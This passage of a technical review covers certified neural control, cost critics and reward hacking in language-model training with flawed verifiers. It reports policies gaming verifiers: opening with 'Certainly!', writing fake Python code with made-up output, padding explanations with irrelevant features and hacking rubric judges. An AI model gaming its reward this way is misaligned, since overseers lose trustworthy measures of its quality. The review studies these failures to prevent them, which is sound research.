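A final check confirms that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

If the first stage fails, no choice of last-layer weights within the permitted range can certify that policy on that grid. The first stage failed for the first new obstacle on all four benchmarks, so the policy had to change as well. For most later obstacles, the method started from networks it had already repaired for an earlier obstacle, and the first stage was enough.

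The first repair took between 50 and 932 seconds, depending on the benchmark, and later ones mostly took between 11 and 86 seconds. Retraining from scratch succeeded only for the first obstacle, on three of the four benchmarks, and took about 17 times as long on average. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

### When the dynamics are learned too

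If the equation of motion is unknown, another network can learn it from data, and a solver can check the certificate against the learned model. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) adds a margin to the Lyapunov condition to cover the difference between the model and the real system.

If the model's velocity is never wrong by more than e, and the gradient of V is never longer than M, the true dV/dt can exceed the model's by at most M × e. So if the solver proves that dV/dt < −β in the model, and β is greater than M × e, V also falls in the real system.

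To bound the error at a state and action that nobody sampled, Zhou and colleagues compare them with the nearest sample, at most a distance δ away. Over that distance, the true velocity can change by at most K_f × δ and the model's by at most K_φ × δ, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. If the error at the samples is at most r, then

e ≤ (K_f + K_φ) × δ + r

For a vehicle following a path, they give K_f < 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001, r = 0.007 and M = 4.43. The error is then at most 0.0223, and multiplying by M gives 0.099, just below their margin of 0.1.

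The argument is sound if these numbers are right, but two of them are hard to obtain. K_f describes the unknown system, yet Zhou and colleagues assume it is known, and in this example they calculated it from the true equations. The other number, δ, is 0.0001, so every state they check must be within 0.0001 of a sample. The vehicle has two state variables, and they checked a disc of radius 0.8, which would take at least 64 million samples to cover, even before allowing for different actions.

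CRABS, the algorithm in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022), starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, then repeatedly collects data, refits the dynamics model and the barrier function B, and improves the policy. The dynamics model consists of several networks with different random starting weights. From any state where B ≥ 0, the next state that each network predicts must also have B ≥ 0. This is harder to satisfy where the networks disagree, so the certified set tends to stay small until there is enough data. The formula for B makes it positive at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state, whatever its weights, so training can't produce the zero function.

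During data collection, CRABS samples randomised versions of the policy's action and takes one only if the predicted next states stay in the certified set. Otherwise it uses the certified policy. On four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables, it had no safety violations during training in four runs of each task. The other methods that Luo and Ma tested had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum. A version of CRABS with a fixed, hand-designed barrier function also had many violations, so in this case learning the certificate with the policy made training safer.

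The zero violations don't prove that the certificates were valid. Luo and Ma search for violations by sampling, and they describe using several networks as a heuristic. Networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, and the policy and barrier function could then both fit that mistake. New data from the actual system help correct such errors, but only near the states that the policy visits.

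### Cost critics that underestimate danger

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses no certificate function. The environment assigns a cost to unsafe steps, and a network called a *cost critic* predicts how much cost is still to come. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the predicted quantity as

V_C(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting from state s

where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight. Training then raises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where J_R is the policy's expected reward, J_C its expected cost and d the cost budget. The weight λ grows while the policy is over budget. Even a perfect critic could show only that the average cost is within budget, so some runs could still enter unsafe states.

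A real critic makes errors, and they don't average out, because the policy uses the critic's estimates to choose actions. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are correct on average. But the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four, so if the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, the estimate for that action averages only 9.

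Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify the critic's underestimation of cost as a key reason policies exceed their cost budgets during training. An action with a high reward and an underestimated cost seems attractive and safe, so training shifts the policy toward it. The critic also learns each estimate partly from its own estimate for the next state, which spreads the error to earlier states.

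In two standard methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, the critic's estimates were consistently and significantly lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy, across several simulated tasks. This bias resembles co-adaptation, but only the policy benefits from a low estimate, because the critic is trained to predict costs accurately. The drone's barrier function, by contrast, shared a loss with the policy.

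To correct the critic's bias, MICE stores unsafe states from recent runs and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The weight on this extra cost increases when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in recent runs and decreases when they are above. With MICE, the bias moved close to zero. On four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, the policy stayed within its cost budget throughout training.

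Raising every estimate by replacing the extra cost with a constant didn't work as well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They also prove that the corrected estimates converge to the true optimal values, but the proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, each visited infinitely often, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

MICE can add a state to its memory only after the policy has entered it, so the correction depends on past unsafe behaviour. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing data for applications such as autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

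## Language-model experiments with a verifier that does not change

A cost critic keeps learning while the policy exploits its errors, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the critic's own updates. Many language-model experiments remove those updates by freezing the verifier, so only the policy can adapt. These experiments show how much can go wrong without joint training.

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model writes answers and a program or another model accepts or rejects each one. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers that make mistakes in this kind of training. They concluded that the type of mistake matters more than how often mistakes happen.

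### How training raises whatever the verifier accepts

The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the others less likely. The formula does not account for whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts also gets +1.73. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

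Random mistakes do surprisingly little damage. Suppose the verifier accepts each correct answer with probability TPR and each wrong one with probability FPR, whatever else the answer contains. Correct answers then earn more on average, by

J = TPR − FPR

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised model of GRPO, accuracy climbs toward 100% whenever J is positive and falls toward zero whenever J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive changes only how fast accuracy climbs. But real training stops long before accuracy reaches its limit. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper's own code-writing runs reached about 15% or 16% accuracy with J = 0.3, compared with 20.8% without noise.

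Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of answers, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. With 20% of groups inverted, 60% of the original signal remains on average, because the reversed updates cancel an equal share of the correct ones. The final score stayed within one percentage point of the run without noise, although the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting the results of individual answers did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for inverting whole groups.

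Tolerance of noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that still reached 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of the questions had inverted rewards, compared with 76% without noise. A Llama model collapsed at 30% noise. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the favourable results may reflect the properties of Qwen as much as the effects of noise.

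### Errors the policy can reach

Under random noise, every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, so the policy gains nothing by preferring one wrong answer to another. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, and that 1% of wrong answers contain it at first. The false-positive rate is then 1%, which looks low. But every answer with the phrase earns a reward, so training makes the phrase more common, and the false-positive rate can climb to 100% without any change in the verifier. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger, here the phrase, often enough for training to reinforce it.

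*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It started with a verifier that was always right and added one mistake at a time. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% for the accurate verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the models learned to write fake Python code followed by a made-up output. The verifier still rewarded correct sums, but early in training the models got only about one in five right, while the fake code earned a reward every time.

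To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how answers containing a trigger compare with the average answer when an accurate verifier scores both. They call this the trigger's *conditional advantage*. A trigger that is common at the start leads to collapse if answers containing it score below average, and to a plateau if they score above average. Rare triggers whose answers score below average tend to disappear, because correct answers displace them before the policy learns to use them.

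A verifier with a lower initial error rate can lead to worse training results. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, whether above or below it. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that it covered only one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training against it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

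Policies find such triggers in ordinary verifiers too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers that began with a standard opening. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### Why some loopholes stay small

False positives don't always become more common during training, even when the verifier repeats them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks. One set of runs used the tasks' original tests for the reward, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task, which caught many more errors. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, and the tests accepted the same wrong program every time it appeared.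 But the share of false positives didn't grow over 400 steps, and the two sets of runs ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks.

An experiment with a tiny model offers a possible explanation. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Suppose the verifier accepts 17 for 6 × 7 but rejects it for the other 63 problems. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so each time the verifier rejects 17 on another problem, 17 also becomes less likely as an answer to 6 × 7. If the verifier accepts 17 for every problem, each acceptance makes 17 more likely as an answer to the other problems too.

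Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted. This share fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and averaged 16% when it accepted the same one for all 64 problems. The false-positive rate, measured over all possible answers, was the same in both cases. The rise to 16% is weak evidence by itself, because one of the ten runs reached 56% and the median was below the starting value. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs. At the highest learning rates, even a wrong answer accepted for only one problem became more common. The share was consistently higher when problems had the same accepted wrong answer, but whether it rose above its starting value depended on the learning rate.

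This could explain why Zhang's false positives remained steady. A mistake that earns reward through a gap in one task's tests seldom does so on another task, whereas "python" worked on every sum. Zhang's models were small and the training was short, so a larger policy might still have learned to use the gaps.

### An experiment with the true score in view

Developers usually can't see any of this in the training record. Suppose the share of answers the verifier accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The reward goes up, even though accepted correct answers fall from 45% of all answers to 42%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no analysis of the record alone can reliably detect this. The record contains only prompts, answers, verdicts and values calculated from them, all of which would be the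 same whether an accepted answer was right or wrong, so detecting the problem requires labels from outside the record.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can calculate the true score of every answer. A language model is given a request, the rules that determine whether an AI agent may use a tool, and the resulting decision, which it explains in two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data, so there are 124,416 possible requests.

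Suppose a rule blocks interns from sending anything to a public website. If an intern tries to do so, "intern" and "public website" are enough to settle the decision, whatever the other eight features are. Neither is enough alone, so together they form a *minimal sufficient reason*. The program finds all such reasons by checking every possible request. It then scores an explanation on two measures:

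- *precision*: the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason
- *recall*: the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it covers best

The true score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of faulty verifier, each with an error at one stage of this calculation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each one, while the exact program scored every answer in the background. They measured the results on 96 requests under rule sets that the model had not trained on. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

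| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards (one figure per run) |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Old rules, with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model that identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
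| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The exact reward raised the score to 0.871 on average. The verifier in the last row, the *sufficiency proxy*, gives a full score whenever the cited features determine the decision. Citing more features can never lower this score, so the policy learned to add irrelevant ones. In the run that ended at a true score of 0.667, the proxy score was 0.940. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the proxy gave it 1.00. The verifier that checked only recall had the same weakness and gave 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

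The verifier with the old rules was often wrong, and in one rule set a single missing rule changed 10% of all decisions. It scored the policy far too low, yet the policy ended up about as good as one trained with the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this verifier still ranked explanations nearly correctly, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking. Its errors also depended largely on the request, which the policy doesn't choose, whereas the policy could use padding every time. They conclude that policies exploit "optimism about a behaviour the policy can reach".

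Both parts of that condition matter. The verifier that checked only the decision was very optimistic, but nearly every answer already stated the decision correctly. All eight answers in a group usually got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no learning signal. The policy's ability mattered in a later test with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency proxy did almost no harm when the model started at 0.672, but it lowered the score by 0.087 after better preparation had raised the starting score to 0.764.

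Heavy noise lowered the true score about as much as padding did. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features means that about 80% of answers contain at least one misreading, so the noise is much heavier than a 15% chance of error in a single verdict. But the noisy verifier's own score was also low. At a 30% misreading rate, it was 0.456 during training, while the true score ended at 0.641. Anyone monitoring the noisy verifier's score would have seen a disappointing run, whereas the sufficiency proxy's score was near-perfect for a policy that had become worse.

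The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. Compared with the exact reward, the sufficiency proxy lowered performance by about 0.22 in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten further runs with different software and settings. All ten showed some damage, and in seven it exceeded two standard errors. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it. They also found that an unstable training method can produce damage that looks like the effect of a faulty verifier. In an earlier version without limits on the size of each update, one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401.

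### Rubrics with a weak and a strong verifier

For medical advice or open questions in science, no program can calculate a true score. Developers often write a *rubric* for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not influence the training.

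Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

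Such a share can rise because false credits become more common or because true ones run out. But the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, also declined under the weak verifier. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong verifier it was still improving at the end. A constant bias in either judge wouldn't explain the divergence because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

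The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that were not in the answer, or accepted something that was only roughly on topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the answers that the verifier already misjudged, rather than answers that led to new kinds of error.

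The rubrics remained flawed even with a stronger verifier. On the medical questions, the panel of three judges preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original model for 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. When the same judges compared overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original model for 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. Compared with the weak verifier, the strong one reduced the loss of overall quality by roughly half or more.

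Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main experiment only once, and their panel consists of language models that may miss the same flaws as the verifiers. A policy can also fool a reference judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that don't reason before scoring gained reward while a stronger judge's scores fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the stronger judge too. Gupta and Joshi describe the second result as hacking that had moved to the stronger judge. If both judges accept the same bad answers, the gap between their scores stays small and the method does not detect the problem.

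### What changes when the verifier moves

A fixed verifier accepts the same set of wrong answers throughout training, which changes only how often the policy gives them. Moya and colleagues assume this in their theorems. The verifier's measured accuracy can still change a great deal. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

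When the verifier learns too, the set of wrong answers it accepts changes. An update could close a loophole in time, so experiments with fixed verifiers may overstate the danger. But an update could also add wrong answers to the set or make J negative. Rad and colleagues note that both error rates may drift as the policy and verifier "co-evolve", but their formula gives only the direction of learning at each moment and doesn't predict how the rates will move. An audit before training also becomes less useful, because later updates replace the audited verifier.

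Egashira and colleagues came closest to a changing verifier when they alternated between the faulty one and an accurate one. Using the accurate verifier on every tenth step prevented most of the harm from triggers that caused a plateau, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, so its acceptance no longer indicated whether an answer was correct. The policy had still become good at arithmetic, so no one could have detected this problem from its accuracy.

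However, neither of those verifiers learned from the policy's answers. Hong and colleagues' work on Cooper includes a more direct comparison between a frozen reward model and an updated one.

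## Language-model experiments in which the verifier learns from outside labels

If a verifier keeps learning from outside labels while the policy trains, an exploit becomes easier to catch as it spreads. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, which makes up one output in a thousand, and developers label 32 outputs at every step. The labelled outputs at any given step have only a 3% chance of including such an answer. Once training has made these answers a tenth of all outputs, the chance is 97%. The verifier therefore gets training examples that label the mistake as wrong at about the time the mistake starts to raise the policy's reward. More preparation can't give a frozen verifier the same protection, because developers can't label outputs before a policy has produced them.

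The argument can fail because the exploit may be mislabelled, the verifier may be unable to learn to recognise it, or the policy may no longer be able to unlearn it by the time the verifier recognises it.

### Retraining in rounds

The idea predates most language-model training. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games using a reward predictor that learned from people's comparisons of short clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they instead collected them only at the start, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys.

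Developers of language models often retrain the reward model in rounds, using new preferences between the latest policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million. They replaced the human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth.

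In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round this took four times as much data as in the first. Using only the latest preferences still gave a substantial improvement, so fresh labels help even without an increase in data. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

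The best results also depended on restarting the policy from the original model in every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept improving. Starting from a blend of old and new policies helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Joint training has no such restart, so the verifier has to catch an exploit before the policy has overoptimised beyond recovery.

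The verifier also needs enough labels. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), reward models learn from attempts by the policy and score its individual actions. When a reward model learned from 10,000 attempts, the scores it gave kept rising during policy training, while the policy's true success rate peaked and then fell.

Retraining a verifier on known exploits can leave it open to others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a mental-health counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. When the policy was trained against the frozen reward model, its score on a separate benchmark, MindEval, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39 while its reward kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about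 60%.

Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 pairs of replies to the reward model's original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, one reply showed a known exploit and the other showed none. A policy trained against the new reward model still hacked it, mostly in new ways. The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The choice of pairs may be partly to blame. The preferred replies all came from the top quarter by the original reward model's scores, so the new data could pass on any bias in that model that nobody had noticed yet.

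The paper's own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and corrects its score during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and can write one new penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. Another model checks every reply, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. With Dynalize, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Corrections may therefore work better when they are updated as the policy changes. However, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, which may have favoured Dynalize. The decline without penalties seems better supported, since it also appeared with a different judge, Kimi K3, whose scores fell from 3.85 to 3.59.

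### How Cooper updates its reward model

Cooper, the mathematics system described at the start, updates the reward model itself at every step. Before joint training begins, Hong and colleagues train a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters on 58,700 answers. They keep only answers that a rule-based program, Math-Verify, and a language model label alike. Each step of joint training then proceeds as follows:

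1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem and learns from the reward model's scores.
2. Math-Verify compares the same answers with the reference, and one that it accepts, chosen at random, becomes the positive example.
3. A copy of the policy's original model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the new version, the copy tries again.
4. The reward model trains on the pair. If there is no valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem.

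The loss for a pair is

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the reward model's raw scores for the correct and the rewritten answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the correct one leads by 3, the loss is 0.05. A reward model that gives every answer top marks therefore has a high loss, and training pushes the scores apart.

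The method relies on Math-Verify being more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one. On a benchmark of 1,098 answers, the program accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%. But the benchmark contained 549 correct answers, so its recall was only 63%. It tends to reject answers in formats it can't parse, and 28% of the answers it rejected were correct. Accepted answers are therefore reliable positive examples, but rejected answers are poor negative ones, which is a good reason to create wrong answers by rewriting. The check on a rewritten answer also depends on a rejection, but if the program can parse the original answer, it can probably parse the rewrite too.

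### What Cooper's results show

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with Math-Verify alone and with the same reward model kept frozen. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.57% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.17% | 24.80% |
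| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Two of these figures differ from the averages that Hong and colleagues report. They give 38.91% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but the five scores in that row average 29.17%. Their figure for the Qwen starting model, 54.93%, is also slightly too high. With the corrected figures, training against the frozen reward model lowered Qwen's average score by about 25 percentage points, rather than the 16 they report.

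With the frozen reward model, the collapse began near step 120. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the benchmarks, fell sharply just as the average training reward jumped to nearly 1. Under Cooper, which updates the reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. This difference held for both language models.

It's less clear that Cooper succeeded because the verifier was trained along with the policy. Every update also brought in new labels from Math-Verify, and Math-Verify alone worked almost as well as Cooper, trailing it by 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. When Hong and colleagues rounded the reward model's scores to 0 or 1, to match the form of Math-Verify's verdicts, Cooper's advantage for Qwen fell to 0.38 points. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. Cooper may have succeeded mostly because Math-Verify's labels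 kept the reward model tied to correct answers.

The pairs also offer only indirect protection, because their wrong answers are rewrites of correct ones, not the policy's own exploits. For example, the policy might discover a phrase that earns a high score whether or not the answer is right. If the phrase also appears in correct answers and the rewriting preserves it, both answers in a pair contain it, and the reward model can learn that it doesn't distinguish right from wrong. But if the phrase appears only in wrong answers, no pair contains it, and the reward model isn't directly trained against it. The good final accuracy suggests that no such exploit became dominant in these runs, but a different policy might find one.

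Hong and colleagues also report that the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of answers, stayed around 89.7% throughout joint training, fluctuating by less than half a point. This shows that the updates didn't damage the reward model's general ability, but it doesn't show how well the model judged the policy's latest answers. The policy exploited the frozen reward model even though that model's accuracy on VerifyBench also stayed constant, at 89.42%. A better measure would be the share of the policy's newest wrong answers that the reward model accepts.

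### A frozen critic and one that keeps learning

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the updates. Its 105-million-parameter language model starts from random numbers and refines a whole answer over 64 steps before turning it into text, whereas most language models write one word or word fragment at a time. A critic predicts from the unfinished answer whether a program will accept the finished one.

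The refinement steps are differentiable, so training can use the critic's gradient to change the policy directly in ways that raise the critic's prediction. GRPO instead samples answers and updates the policy from their scores. Using the gradient makes training resemble the gradient attacks that control researchers use to find counterexamples, and the critic's errors should be easier to exploit.

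The main comparison uses Game24, a puzzle in which the player must reach 24 from four numbers. A program checks each solution exactly. In the joint version, every iteration updates the policy once and then generates 32 new answers for the program to check. The critic's final layers take two training steps on recent results. Every ten iterations, an automatic test measures how well the critic ranks the latest outcomes. If its ranking has worsened, the critic gets eight extra training steps.

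Han and colleagues also varied the critic's design and how much of it they updated. The policy solved 44.0% of the puzzles before this training.

| Critic | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final layers updated during training | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Whole critic updated | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Final layers updated, but part of the input missing | 47.0% | 12.9% |
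| Final layers updated, but the rest not adapted to the task | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Final layers updated, but the critic started from random weights | 37.9% | 4.1% |

The frozen critic and the best updated one started with the same weights, and their initial predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true outcomes. The frozen critic helped at first. By iteration 250, it gave the policy's unfinished answers about a 95% chance of success, and 78% succeeded. By iteration 1,500, it gave them a nearly 100% chance, and none succeeded. Training the frozen critic on more data beforehand didn't prevent this collapse.

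This supports the case for a moving verifier more directly than Cooper does, because the two runs differed only in whether the critic kept learning from the program's verdicts. But the last three rows of the table show that updates aren't enough if the critic can't recognise the policy's errors. The policy also did better when most of the critic stayed fixed.

Han and colleagues also found that a critic's accuracy on a fixed policy's outputs is a poor predictor of how useful it is in training. They compared a critic that scores only the whole answer with one that also scores every position in it. The two predicted a fixed policy's outcomes equally well, but in joint training on Game24 the first raised the policy's accuracy to 51.2% and the second to 58.2%. When they swapped the critics partway through training, each policy's accuracy moved to the level associated with its new critic.

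Even good accuracy on the latest outputs may not be enough. On Sudoku, both critics remained very good at separating successful attempts from failed ones as the policy changed, but the policy's accuracy on new puzzles peaked early and then declined. The critics were tested on training puzzles, so the tests may have missed a problem that appeared only on new ones.

The frozen comparison covers only one small puzzle with exact labels. Updating on poor labels can do harm. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies non-language agents whose observed reward can be exploited. In one comparison, the reward model had to stay frozen because, if it had kept learning from that reward, it would have learned to predict the bonus from hacking. Fresh outputs also help little without independent labels. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*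 (2026), an image judge that trained on its own labels for each new batch agreed less with outside judges after every round, and the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

### Labels for the answer but not for the steps

Cooper's reward model and Han and colleagues' critic learn from labels for the same outcome they predict. In *RL Tango* (2025), the labels cover only the final answer, but the verifier also judges each step of the reasoning. PRIME, an earlier method, similarly derives scores for parts of an answer from labels for the whole answer and updates the scoring model during training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

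RL Tango's policy is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics, and its verifier is a general Qwen model of the same size. The verifier receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. It comments on each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. After 40 warm-up steps for the verifier, training alternates three policy updates with one verifier update.

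The policy gets one reward for matching the reference answer and another for its steps. In a solution with K steps, each step earns 1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if not. Training turns the two rewards into separate advantages and combines them:

advantage = (1 − α) × answer advantage + α × step advantage

With GRPO, α falls gradually from 0.1 to 0.001, which limits the risk of reward hacking later in training. The verifier receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the reference answer, and up to 0.8 more for following the required format. It receives no labels for individual steps.

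Early in RL Tango's training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect, even though its labels were accurate. Some of Hammond and Adam-Day's verifiers had also become too strict. RL Tango corrects its verifier's bias by weighting correct and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their numbers, so each solution of the rarer kind counts more. With 10 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, which raises the correct solutions' share of the total weight from a tenth to a quarter.

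After 200 policy updates, RL Tango averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with only the answer reward. RL Tango needed about 60 policy updates to match ordinary GRPO's final MATH500 accuracy, but this count excludes the compute used to run and train the verifier. A version trained for 300 updates averaged 49.5%, compared with 44.8% for PRIME. These gains are much larger than Cooper's gain over its rule, and they suggest that judgements of individual steps can add useful information to a correct-answer reward.

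These experiments are weaker evidence that a verifier updated during training resists exploitation. The policy is always rewarded for correct answers, and the verifier's influence fades as training continues, so even a badly flawed verifier could do little damage later. *RL Tango* argues that written verdicts are harder to exploit because the verifier samples them at random. But if a verifier marks a certain kind of bad step correct nine times out of ten, the policy still gains on average by writing such steps.

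A smaller experiment compares joint training with training only the verifier or only the policy, each a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task is to join the last letters of a list of words, so a program can check every step. When only the verifier trained, its progress soon levelled off, because the fixed policy gave it no new kinds of solution to learn from. When only the policy trained, its accuracy didn't improve for the first 20 training steps, and it ended up less accurate than a policy trained with no verifier. Joint training produced the most accurate policy, and the verifier's judgements of individual solution steps steadily improved.

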